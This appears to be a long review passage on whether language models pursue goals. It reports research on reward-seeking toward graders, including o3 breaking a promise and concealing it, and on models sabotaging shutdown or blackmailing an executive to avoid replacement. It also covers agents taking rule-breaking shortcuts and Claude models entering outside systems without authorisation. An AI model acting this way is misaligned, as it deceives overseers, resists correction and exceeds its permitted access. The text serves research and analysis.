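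The researchers first taught the model to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly if the label is A and refuses if it is B, while Bob does the reverse. Each begins by giving their name, which shows which policy produced the response. After training on 1,500 examples, the model responded as each character about half the time, whichever label it saw.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with label A. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, not on the name. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma model's 65%, while its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. When the researchers trained on B instead, the model came to answer as Bob, and its accuracy on A fell sharply. They found the same pattern with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters,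 and when they replaced the labels with two different collections of questions.

A simple calculation shows why. Treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight wᵢ and earns an average reward of rᵢ on the training prompts. The average reward of the whole mixture is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Each weight depends on an adjustable score, with a higher score giving a higher weight (wᵢ is proportional to e raised to the power of the score). If training follows the gradient of R, the score of policy i changes at the rate

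wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

Suppose Alice earns 0.65 on A and Bob earns nothing. With equal weights, R is 0.325, so Alice's score rises at a rate of about 0.16 and Bob's falls at the same rate, whatever either character does on B.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one tends towards zero. If several policies tie for the best reward, the one that began with the most weight keeps gaining weight relative to the others. This result bears on Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which assumes that training picks at random from all the goals compatible with it. In the mixture model, policies that do equally well in training do not have equal chances, because training amplifies whatever leaning the model had at the start.

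An observer who saw only the second stage would have seen the model get better at answering questions, concluded that its goal was to answer them correctly, and expected it to do so on B. That expectation would have been wrong, even though the model had the ability, since it could answer the same questions when the label was A. The researchers expected this result only because they had put the two policies in the model themselves.

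This seems to conflict with the results on flags, where Qwen stopped responding to a tag that never varied in training. Gemma's label also never varied during its training on A, but the model kept treating A and B differently. The first stage had linked Gemma's behaviour on the two labels through the names, so making it more like Alice on A also made it more likely to refuse on B. Whether an ordinary model behaves like Qwen or like Gemma depends on the connections it has already learned, and the training prompts don't show what those are.

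A larger version used six labels and 20 policies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer. The researchers trained the model on labels A, D and F. The model came to follow the one policy that answered all three. Its accuracy on those labels rose to about 60%, and its accuracy on the other three fell to zero. The researchers meant the experiment to resemble a deceptive model that uses training to learn more precisely which tasks its developers check.

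Another version tests a remedy: continuing to train a model on recent tasks after its release. Each question has a year from 2024 to 2027, and each of three policies answers questions up to its own cutoff year and refuses later ones. At first, the model mostly followed the policy with the 2024 cutoff. Training on questions from 2025 made it use the 2025 cutoff in 81% of cases, and further training on questions from 2026 made it use the 2026 cutoff in 96%. Its accuracy on questions from 2027 was zero throughout.

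The result was partly guaranteed, because none of the three policies answered questions from 2027, so training could not select one that did. Training a real model can change its policies as well as select among them. Barzdukas and colleagues present their models as proof that such failures are possible, but leave open how likely they are. Still, the year experiment shows that repeatedly correcting a model on the latest tasks could appear to work each time without fixing its behaviour on the next ones.

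### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers built the link between Alice's answers and her refusals on purpose. Models also pick up links from the text they first learn to predict, and narrow training can reveal them. The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns to do one harmful thing starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* gives figures for the insecure-code experiment that the persona selection model tries to explain. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the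 original model gave none.

The obvious goal to attribute to the trained model was writing code with security holes, which implies nothing about enslaving humans. "Harm people" would have been a better guess, but it would not have predicted that four in five answers to the selected questions would show no misalignment. The researchers who discovered the effect call it counterintuitive. The persona selection model came later and was partly based on the discovery, so the fact that it explains the effect is weaker evidence for it than a prediction would have been.

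In *weird generalisation*, the broad effects of training are strange but not necessarily malicious. After training on outdated names for birds, for example, a model took on the persona of someone living in the 19th century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for producing such cases in bulk. The system generated datasets of about 150 prompts and answers, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on each, and measured whether this made a chosen behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, more common. It kept datasets that looked like ordinary training data and whose effects were hard for other language models to predict. This produced 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours. Many had the same effect on larger models and on models from other families.

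Ye and colleagues then tested whether people can predict what training will do. They showed machine learning researchers examples from 64 datasets and asked which behaviour training on each dataset would produce. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

These figures do not measure how predictable training usually is, because the system searched for surprising datasets, although the 64 varied in how surprising they were. It also counted any reliable increase in a behaviour as an effect, even if the behaviour remained rare. But the people in the study did little better than chance even though they could read the data. The language model scored higher, so the data did contain useful clues. We do not know whether it used them by attributing a goal to the trained model.

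Such surprises also occur outside experiments. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic found after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest, and used this finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a fine-tuned model shows a behaviour in the domain it was trained on and in another domain. The two rates lie close to a straight line after a *probit* transformation, which converts each percentage to a position on a bell curve. For a given pair of domains, the line is largely the same across model families and sizes, as long as training updates the whole network.

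Suppose, for example, that such a line always puts the rate in the second domain one standard deviation lower on the bell curve than in the first. A model that gives bad medical advice 84% of the time would then give bad financial advice 50% of the time, and one that gives bad medical advice 50% of the time would give bad financial advice 16% of the time. We could then predict behaviour in a new domain without referring to goals. But someone must first measure the line for that pair of domains, which nobody can do for a situation that no model has encountered.

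Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the internal activity a question produces in a model before narrow fine-tuning partly predicts how misaligned the model's answer to that question will be afterwards. This fits the idea that training strengthens existing links.

Other results suggest that these links are fragile. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applies the same insecure-code training to versions of a model saved at different points while it was learning to predict text. Some versions became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect switched several times between earlier and later versions. A prediction based on the insecure-code data and the attributed goal would have been the same for every version.

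The context of training also affects how far a new habit spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to work the word "Goblin" into its answers, using a different *system message* (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) in each training run. It then tested each model with the other system messages. How often a model still used the word varied widely with the message used in its training.

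### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To tell a reward-seeker from a model that wants what its developers want, researchers need a situation where the two aims conflict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such a situation by changing what models believed about the *grader*, the automated process that scores their work. They describe this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and in a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

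They did this with invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and textbooks. For one copy of a model, the documents described a world in which the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users prefer explicit loops. For a second copy, they reversed the two preferences. After training each copy on its own documents, the researchers gave both the same programming tasks and calculated

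grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them.

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. The documents described what the grader and the users prefer but not how AI models behave, so a model could not produce a gap by imitating AIs in the documents. The two preferences also had to conflict. If the documents had described only the grader's liking for comprehensions, a model that cared about users might have guessed that users liked comprehensions too.

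To check the method, Højmark and colleagues made versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please one party. On short Python tasks, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the documents set the grader against users. The method identified the right party in most other cases, although the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. In the same comparison for another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

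They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single run of reinforcement learning for capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks but small or uncertain on others. When the documents set two of the grader's opponents against each other, the gap changed comparatively little, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

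A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the opposite. The table gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
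|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

Here, attributing a goal did predict the result. Højmark and colleagues had reasoned that pleasing the grader increases reward under almost any reward function, so reinforcement learning should strengthen that aim. They therefore expected the late version to be more sensitive to beliefs about the grader. The prediction also went beyond a list of the model's habits. To act on an invented preference for single quotation marks, for example, a model has to recall the preference and apply it to the code it is writing. In one transcript, the late version considers what the grader will check, decides to break its promise and does so without telling the supervisor.

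This is evidence for both parts of the generalisation assumption, but only in situations close to training. The tests were mostly short programming tasks, similar to those reinforcement learning had prepared o3 for, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. A model may think about graders when it writes code but hardly at all in conversation. Their definition also covers both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and a schemer that seeks it as a means to something else. The two would behave similarly in all of the tests and might differ only when no grader could affect them.

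The upward trend comes from a single training run. Negative results, like vigji's for Olmo 3, are hard to interpret because a model that shows no gap may not be reward-seeking, or it may not have learned what the documents said. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before they could measure reward-seeking reliably.

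## How fully models use their abilities for a given goal

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to stack the two tallest of five blocks, and it stacks two others. The agent may be bad at measuring blocks. It may have misread a label and believed a short block was tall, so its choice made sense given its belief. Or it may have been able to find the tallest blocks but not made the effort.

Step 4 of the argument from training to power-seeking, which concerns competence, requires a model to have the relevant abilities and to use them for its goal. More skill would help an agent that is bad at measuring, but it might make little difference to one that does not use the skill it has.

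### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define *goal-directedness* as a model's tendency to use its available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it by comparing how well the model does with how well it could do:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

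A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

To estimate what a model could do, the researchers split a task into subtasks and tested each one separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10% per measurement. For the subtask, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulated a builder that made the same errors as the model did in that subtask and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

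With five blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5 cm. Suppose model A's estimates let its simulated builder average 17 cm, but the model itself averages only 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. Model B is worse at measuring, so its simulated builder averages 16 cm. If model B also averages 16 cm, it scores 1. The two models build equally tall towers on average, but only model B builds them as tall as its estimates allow.

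Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of similar height. In some of these, the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia.

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most did not make full use of their abilities, although no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and their small shortfall from a full score may have been due to chance.

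The models often took too few measurements. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measures each block once, writes that it should probably take more measurements, and starts building anyway. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell far short of its estimated ability.

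Much stronger models have been released since these eight. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, as leading models now do, but excluded them because they often made up the environment's replies. We can therefore infer little about current models from the scores, though the method still applies to them.

A low score also does not show that a model lacks goals, because the method only measures pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short and finish promptly might stop measuring early because it is pursuing those aims well. If a model is also careless on the subtasks, the method will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, including one where the tower fell down and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the method measures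 a fairly general trait, but all the tasks used blocks.

### Mistaken beliefs in a grid world

A model's beliefs are hard to infer from its behaviour alone. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also looked for them inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move one square at a time through a grid to a goal square. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, so the model didn't have to explore. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes without loops.

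The model chose a best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It never made a mistake on grids without inner walls, but its accuracy fell to 67% in the mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A habit like the CoinRun agent's tendency to go right would have shown up in these tests, so "reach the goal square" was a better description of the model's behavior.

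The researchers then trained probes on the model's internal activity to predict what each square contained. The best probes were right about 70% of the time. The resulting maps were imprecise. They placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls.

Another set of probes predicted the model's next moves. One probe, using activity from just before the model began to reason about its first move, predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. So the model had at least a rough plan. After the model had reasoned, the next move became easier to predict, but sequences of five or more moves became harder to predict, and the map became harder to decode. Reasoning may shift the model's focus from the whole route to the next step.

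Arghal and colleagues measured how many mistakes came from false beliefs by checking whether moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. On average, 58% would have been, with a range from 37% in the mazes to 88% in grids with few walls. An observer who compared what the model did only with the real grid would have counted these moves as failures to pursue the goal competently.

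The 58% may be too high, because there are only four possible moves, so some will fit a wrong map by coincidence. The recovered maps also predicted the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real grid did. The researchers suggest this is because they had to pick one position each for the agent and the goal from a blurred map. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes found. In preliminary tests, editing the model's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once.

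Objects that only looked useful also misled the model. When a locked door blocked its way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key, which was now useless, in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on identical grids with no key.

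Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues' agent similarly collected more keys than it could use. In the version with the locked door, the model may have fetched the key partly because it had worked out that it needed it, but the other versions show that it is also drawn to keys that serve no purpose. Someone who had seen only the locked-door version would probably give just the first explanation.

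### Goal drift over long runs

Navigating a grid takes few moves, but on longer tasks an agent may gradually stop pursuing its goal, which researchers call *goal drift*. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by putting four models in charge of an investment fund in a simulated stock market. The system message gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. News articles and emails then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without instructing it to change.

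The drift score is the share of its budget an agent invests in suitable stocks without this pressure, minus the share it invests in them under pressure. If an agent invests 80% in low-emission stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. After 30 simulated quarters, agents with a profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with a low-emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell considerably when the system message added that the agent's assigned goal was its only goal.

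Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models in the study, drifted most from the goal of profit when the message lacked this addition, which suggests that drift is not only a failure of competence. The researchers also found that emails worked better when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example towards pension funds, than when they bluntly demanded a change. A model trained to be helpful may have been pursuing helpfulness more broadly when it departed from the goal in its instructions.

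In a harder test, the agent had to build up the fund by maximising profit, then return to its real goal of reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the first phase lasted 64 quarters. But in the most difficult version, it often failed to sell the polluting stocks it already had. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profit.

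An agent may keep chasing profit after the switch because it is copying its own earlier behaviour, which is a simpler explanation than that it has come to value money for its own sake. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the agent's responses from the first phase with meaningless strings of characters. The more of these strings there were, the worse the agent did afterwards. Because the strings express no goal, copying them would not mean the agent had adopted a new one. Filling the conversation with the same amount of repetitive text from the user had much less effect, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause. The researchers consider the evidence for copying only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

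Newer models drift less under direct pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most state-of-the-art models kept to their goal in a similar simulation. But when the researchers had them take over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, many followed its drift. The instructions still stated the original goal, so an observer relying on them would have predicted these models' behavior incorrectly.

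### Systematic and random errors

If a model fails because it consistently pursues the wrong goal, it should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test whether models do this by giving them the same task many times and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers call variance as a share of total error *error-incoherence*. For example, suppose the correct answer is 10:

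| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 10 or 16, equally often | 9 | 9 | 50% |

They applied versions of this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on tasks that included science questions and real software bugs. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Longer attempts were also more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same question, although they were about equally accurate, so the pattern was not only due to harder tasks taking longer.

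Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to become less consistent, but this trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the networks' ability to head for the lowest point improved faster than their ability to follow a long path there reliably.

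Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This is some evidence against expecting competent pursuit of any goal far from training. But error-incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If a larger model reduces bias² from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 4, its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though both have shrunk.

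Random errors can also come from ignorance. A student who does not know an answer may guess differently each time, even though they always want to pass the exam. The researchers reduced this problem on multiple-choice questions by letting models give a probability for each option, but a model may still misjudge how much it knows.

The tasks also had clear correct answers, and the researchers believe the models' training objectives matched them well. But they worry that where a training objective is flawed, the resulting bias would become the main source of error as models improve and other errors disappear. The later versions of o3, which sided more with the grader, may show such a bias.

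Some random error is easy to remove by averaging. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's responses to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of responses, while bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world often can't average over attempts, because it can't undo one and start again, so it has to notice and correct its mistakes as it goes.

### What long tasks show

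Agents' success at long tasks suggests that they are using their abilities more fully for a given goal. The non-profit evaluator METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for software tasks as 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that the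 November update, which added much longer tasks, found some abilities still improving exponentially.

The rate of improvement is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

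Even with that uncertainty, an agent must leave very few mistakes uncorrected to succeed at such long tasks. If a task takes 1,000 actions and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent that succeeds half the time can make such a mistake in only about one action in 1,400. This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' results, because errors can become rarer while those that remain become more random. Success at such long tasks is strong evidence that models can use their abilities effectively over many steps in software tasks of this kind.

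The evidence is weaker for other kinds of work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Across tasks of all lengths, they succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. We cannot tell from these figures whether the agents lacked ability or did not fully use it. Everitt and colleagues' method could help separate the two, but it requires a task with clear subtasks, and designing a useful evaluation may not have any.

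Even on software, a long time horizon does not show that a model pursues one goal stably. Lee points out that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas goals in real workplaces may change as people work. Such tasks specify a goal and usually include nothing meant to draw the agent away from it, unlike the stock-market simulation, which used emails to do so. An agent could therefore have a horizon of many hours and still drift from its goal under pressure.

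Success on an automatically scored task also doesn't show which goal the agent was pursuing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The agents may lack the skill to do well on the parts of the job that automatic scoring doesn't check, or they may be trying only to satisfy the checks.

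Finally, each task comes with its own goal. An agent that does a day's work speeding up one company's database may next do the same for a competitor. A long time horizon is therefore as compatible with MacDermott's context-dependent planner as with an AI with one fixed goal.

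## Instrumental behaviour in tests and in deployed agents

Researchers do not need to settle whether a model has one fixed goal before testing whether it takes the steps that instrumental convergence predicts, because such steps can also help with a single task. Establishing why a model took such a step is harder. The model may have worked out that the step would serve its goal, or it may have misread its instructions or repeated a pattern from its training.

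### Shortcuts in realistic tasks

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven kinds of work that a company might give to a remote assistant. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which in most versions broke a rule. In one task, the agent has to keep a team's cloud services running when the team is short of credits. It can scale the services down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent must submit some analyses before the company retires the virtual machine that the agent is using, and the shortcut is to interfere with the shutdown. The prompts did not mention the shortcuts, so the agents had to find them among the files and tools.

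The researchers wrote eight versions of each task, and every model attempted each version three times, for 1,680 attempts in all. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 66.3% of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9% of the cases. The shortcuts were equally useful to every model, so their usefulness alone cannot explain why some models took them much more often.

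The eight versions help to show what made the difference. Each accounts for 210 attempts:

| Version of the task | Shortcuts taken | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 | Baseline |
| Agent is watched | 6 | +1.0 points |
| Rule is vague | 14 | +4.8 points |
| Success is critical | 4 | 0.0 points |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | 3 | −0.5 points from the critical version |
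| Shortcut allowed | 17 | +6.2 points |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 | −7.6 points from the allowed version |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | +15.7 points |

(The figure for the watched version is what remains of the 86 cases after subtracting the others.)

Agents took a permitted shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and only once when it did not, which is the clearest sign of instrumental reasoning. An agent that merely associated such shortcuts with progress, as the grid-world agent seems to have done with keys, should have taken them about as often whether or not they helped. None of these 18 cases is misbehaviour, because the shortcuts were permitted.

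Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect. When it was open, agents completed 98.9% of tasks, so they rarely needed a shortcut. Higher stakes made no difference, but we can learn little from this because an agent that can succeed within the rules gains nothing by breaking them. No version combined critical stakes with a blocked procedure, which would have tested whether models weigh the importance of success against the rules.

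When the official procedure was blocked, agents still avoided the shortcut in 173 of 210 attempts. In one version of the cloud-services task, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both used the permitted measures and were still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Anyone who attributed the goal of completing tasks to both models would have been wrong about GPT-5.5.

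Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also had AI models review the transcripts of the 86 cases. In 83 of them, the reviews supported the interpretation that the agent took a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of these, the agent tried the official procedure first. The researchers found no evidence of coherent planning against users. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most cases, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts when the official procedure was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers added a general reminder about policy, stated the specific rule in the prompt, or gave the agent an accepted way to report that it was stuck.

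The tasks were short, had no real users or irreversible consequences, and resembled the work that developers train agents to do, so the results may not hold in very unfamiliar situations.

### How training and wording change the rate

InstrumentalEval, an older benchmark, consists of 76 written scenarios about behaviours such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deception. The model describes what it would do, and a second model judges the answer. In one scenario, the model is organising a climate conference that some sceptics may disrupt, and it has to describe how it would handle them, including steps "that humans may not immediately notice".

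*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* uses this benchmark to follow one model through its training. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether answers to maths problems, for example, are correct. The researchers tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model. GPT-4o judged the answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged them again as a check:

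| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 88.2% |

The rate rose and then fell well below where it had started, which is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily makes models more inclined to seek power. More than half of the rise also came before reinforcement learning began. In a larger model from the same family, the rate was also lower after reinforcement learning (22.4%) than after the first stage (35.5%), though the researchers did not test the versions in between.

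The peak is the least reliable figure. The two judges agreed on only 68.75% of answers on average, and on little more than half at step 200. The drop from the first stage to the last is better supported. The paper's abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for two statistical tests of this drop, but its main text gives 0.009 and 0.02 for the same tests. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

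One possible explanation is that checking answers to maths and coding problems gives a model little reason to gather resources or resist shutdown. But the model may also have become less likely to write about such plans while remaining just as inclined to carry them out. The length limit could have contributed too, because the researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If later versions reasoned for longer, more of their responses would have ended before reaching a plan.

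Small changes to a prompt can have a larger effect than all this training. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short endings to the InstrumentalEval prompts. One told the model to prioritise completing its objective without interruption and to preserve its ability to act. The other forbade deception, resisting shutdown and similar behaviour. The judge found instrumental behaviour in 81.7% of Qwen3-30B Instruct's answers with the first ending and 2.8% with the second.

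The higher figure partly measures obedience, since the first ending almost asks for the behaviour that the judge was looking for. Qwen3 models without instruction training responded less strongly, with a gap of 35 to 42 points between the two endings. Hoscilowicz treats the results as evidence that more capable models need not be harder to control. With the second ending, the larger instruction-trained model had a lower rate than the smaller one (2.8% against 4.2%), but the difference amounts to only about one scenario. A rate from such a benchmark therefore describes a model together with a particular prompt, and gives little evidence about a stable goal.

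### The dispute over shutdown resistance

The same difficulty affects the best-known experiments on whether models resist being switched off. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown and carried on, sometimes even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown.

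Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that this was mostly a response to ambiguous instructions. The user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. In a similar experiment, they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each of several prompts and counted it as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem:

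| What the prompt told the model about shutdown | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Allow it | 84% |
| Allowing it takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini also complied fully under the last two prompts. All three models complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems, although a model that valued its own survival should have objected then too. Gemini may also have been confused about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Its reasoning included speculation about this in 89% of the runs where it had permission to be shut down and still did not comply at once.

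Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive. They too thought the models were trying to complete their task. But when they clarified their own instructions, some models still resisted. Rajamanoharan and Nanda confirmed that Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than theirs. Palisade's researchers also argued that a prompt that removes a behaviour does not explain it, because someone who tries enough prompts can remove almost any behaviour.

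Another critic thought that Rajamanoharan and Nanda's alternative explanation was itself instrumental convergence, because a model that resists shutdown so that it can finish its maths problems reasons as Omohundro's chess-playing robot does. Even if every session gives the model a new goal, it can work out each time that staying on would help. The critic also expected that a prompt forbidding one instrumental step would leave many others open.

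Nanda accepted that the models might reason this way about a particular task, but did not think the experiment gave much evidence of a general tendency to preserve themselves. He considered the difference important for safety because developers can add an overriding rule if a model's goals come from its instructions, but a model with its own lasting goal might ignore that rule. This part of the dispute therefore depends more on how reliably models will follow such rules than on what they did in the experiment.

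Some results are harder to attribute to an assigned task. In an Anthropic experiment with a fictional company, most models blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them, even when they had no explicit goal and the documents described the replacement as having the same aims. Their reasoning cited good service to the company, distrust of the executive, or simply the importance of self-preservation. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes. The scenario was fictional and dramatic, so the models may have been acting out a familiar kind of story.

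Models may also protect other models. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers found this behaviour and suggested that models might have learned it from human writing, in which people protect those they care about. The researchers also suggested that models might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires the model to calculate that another model's survival would serve its goal, so a model may do what instrumental convergence predicts, but for different reasons.

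### Models that entered outside systems

In 2026, several developers reported that their models had done real harm outside a test. A September assessment by Anthropic covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In one, Claude Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for something its plan required, much as we would expect from Bostrom's thesis.

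In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets, apparently because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. The September assessment withdraws this explanation and attributes the incidents to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm to complete the task.

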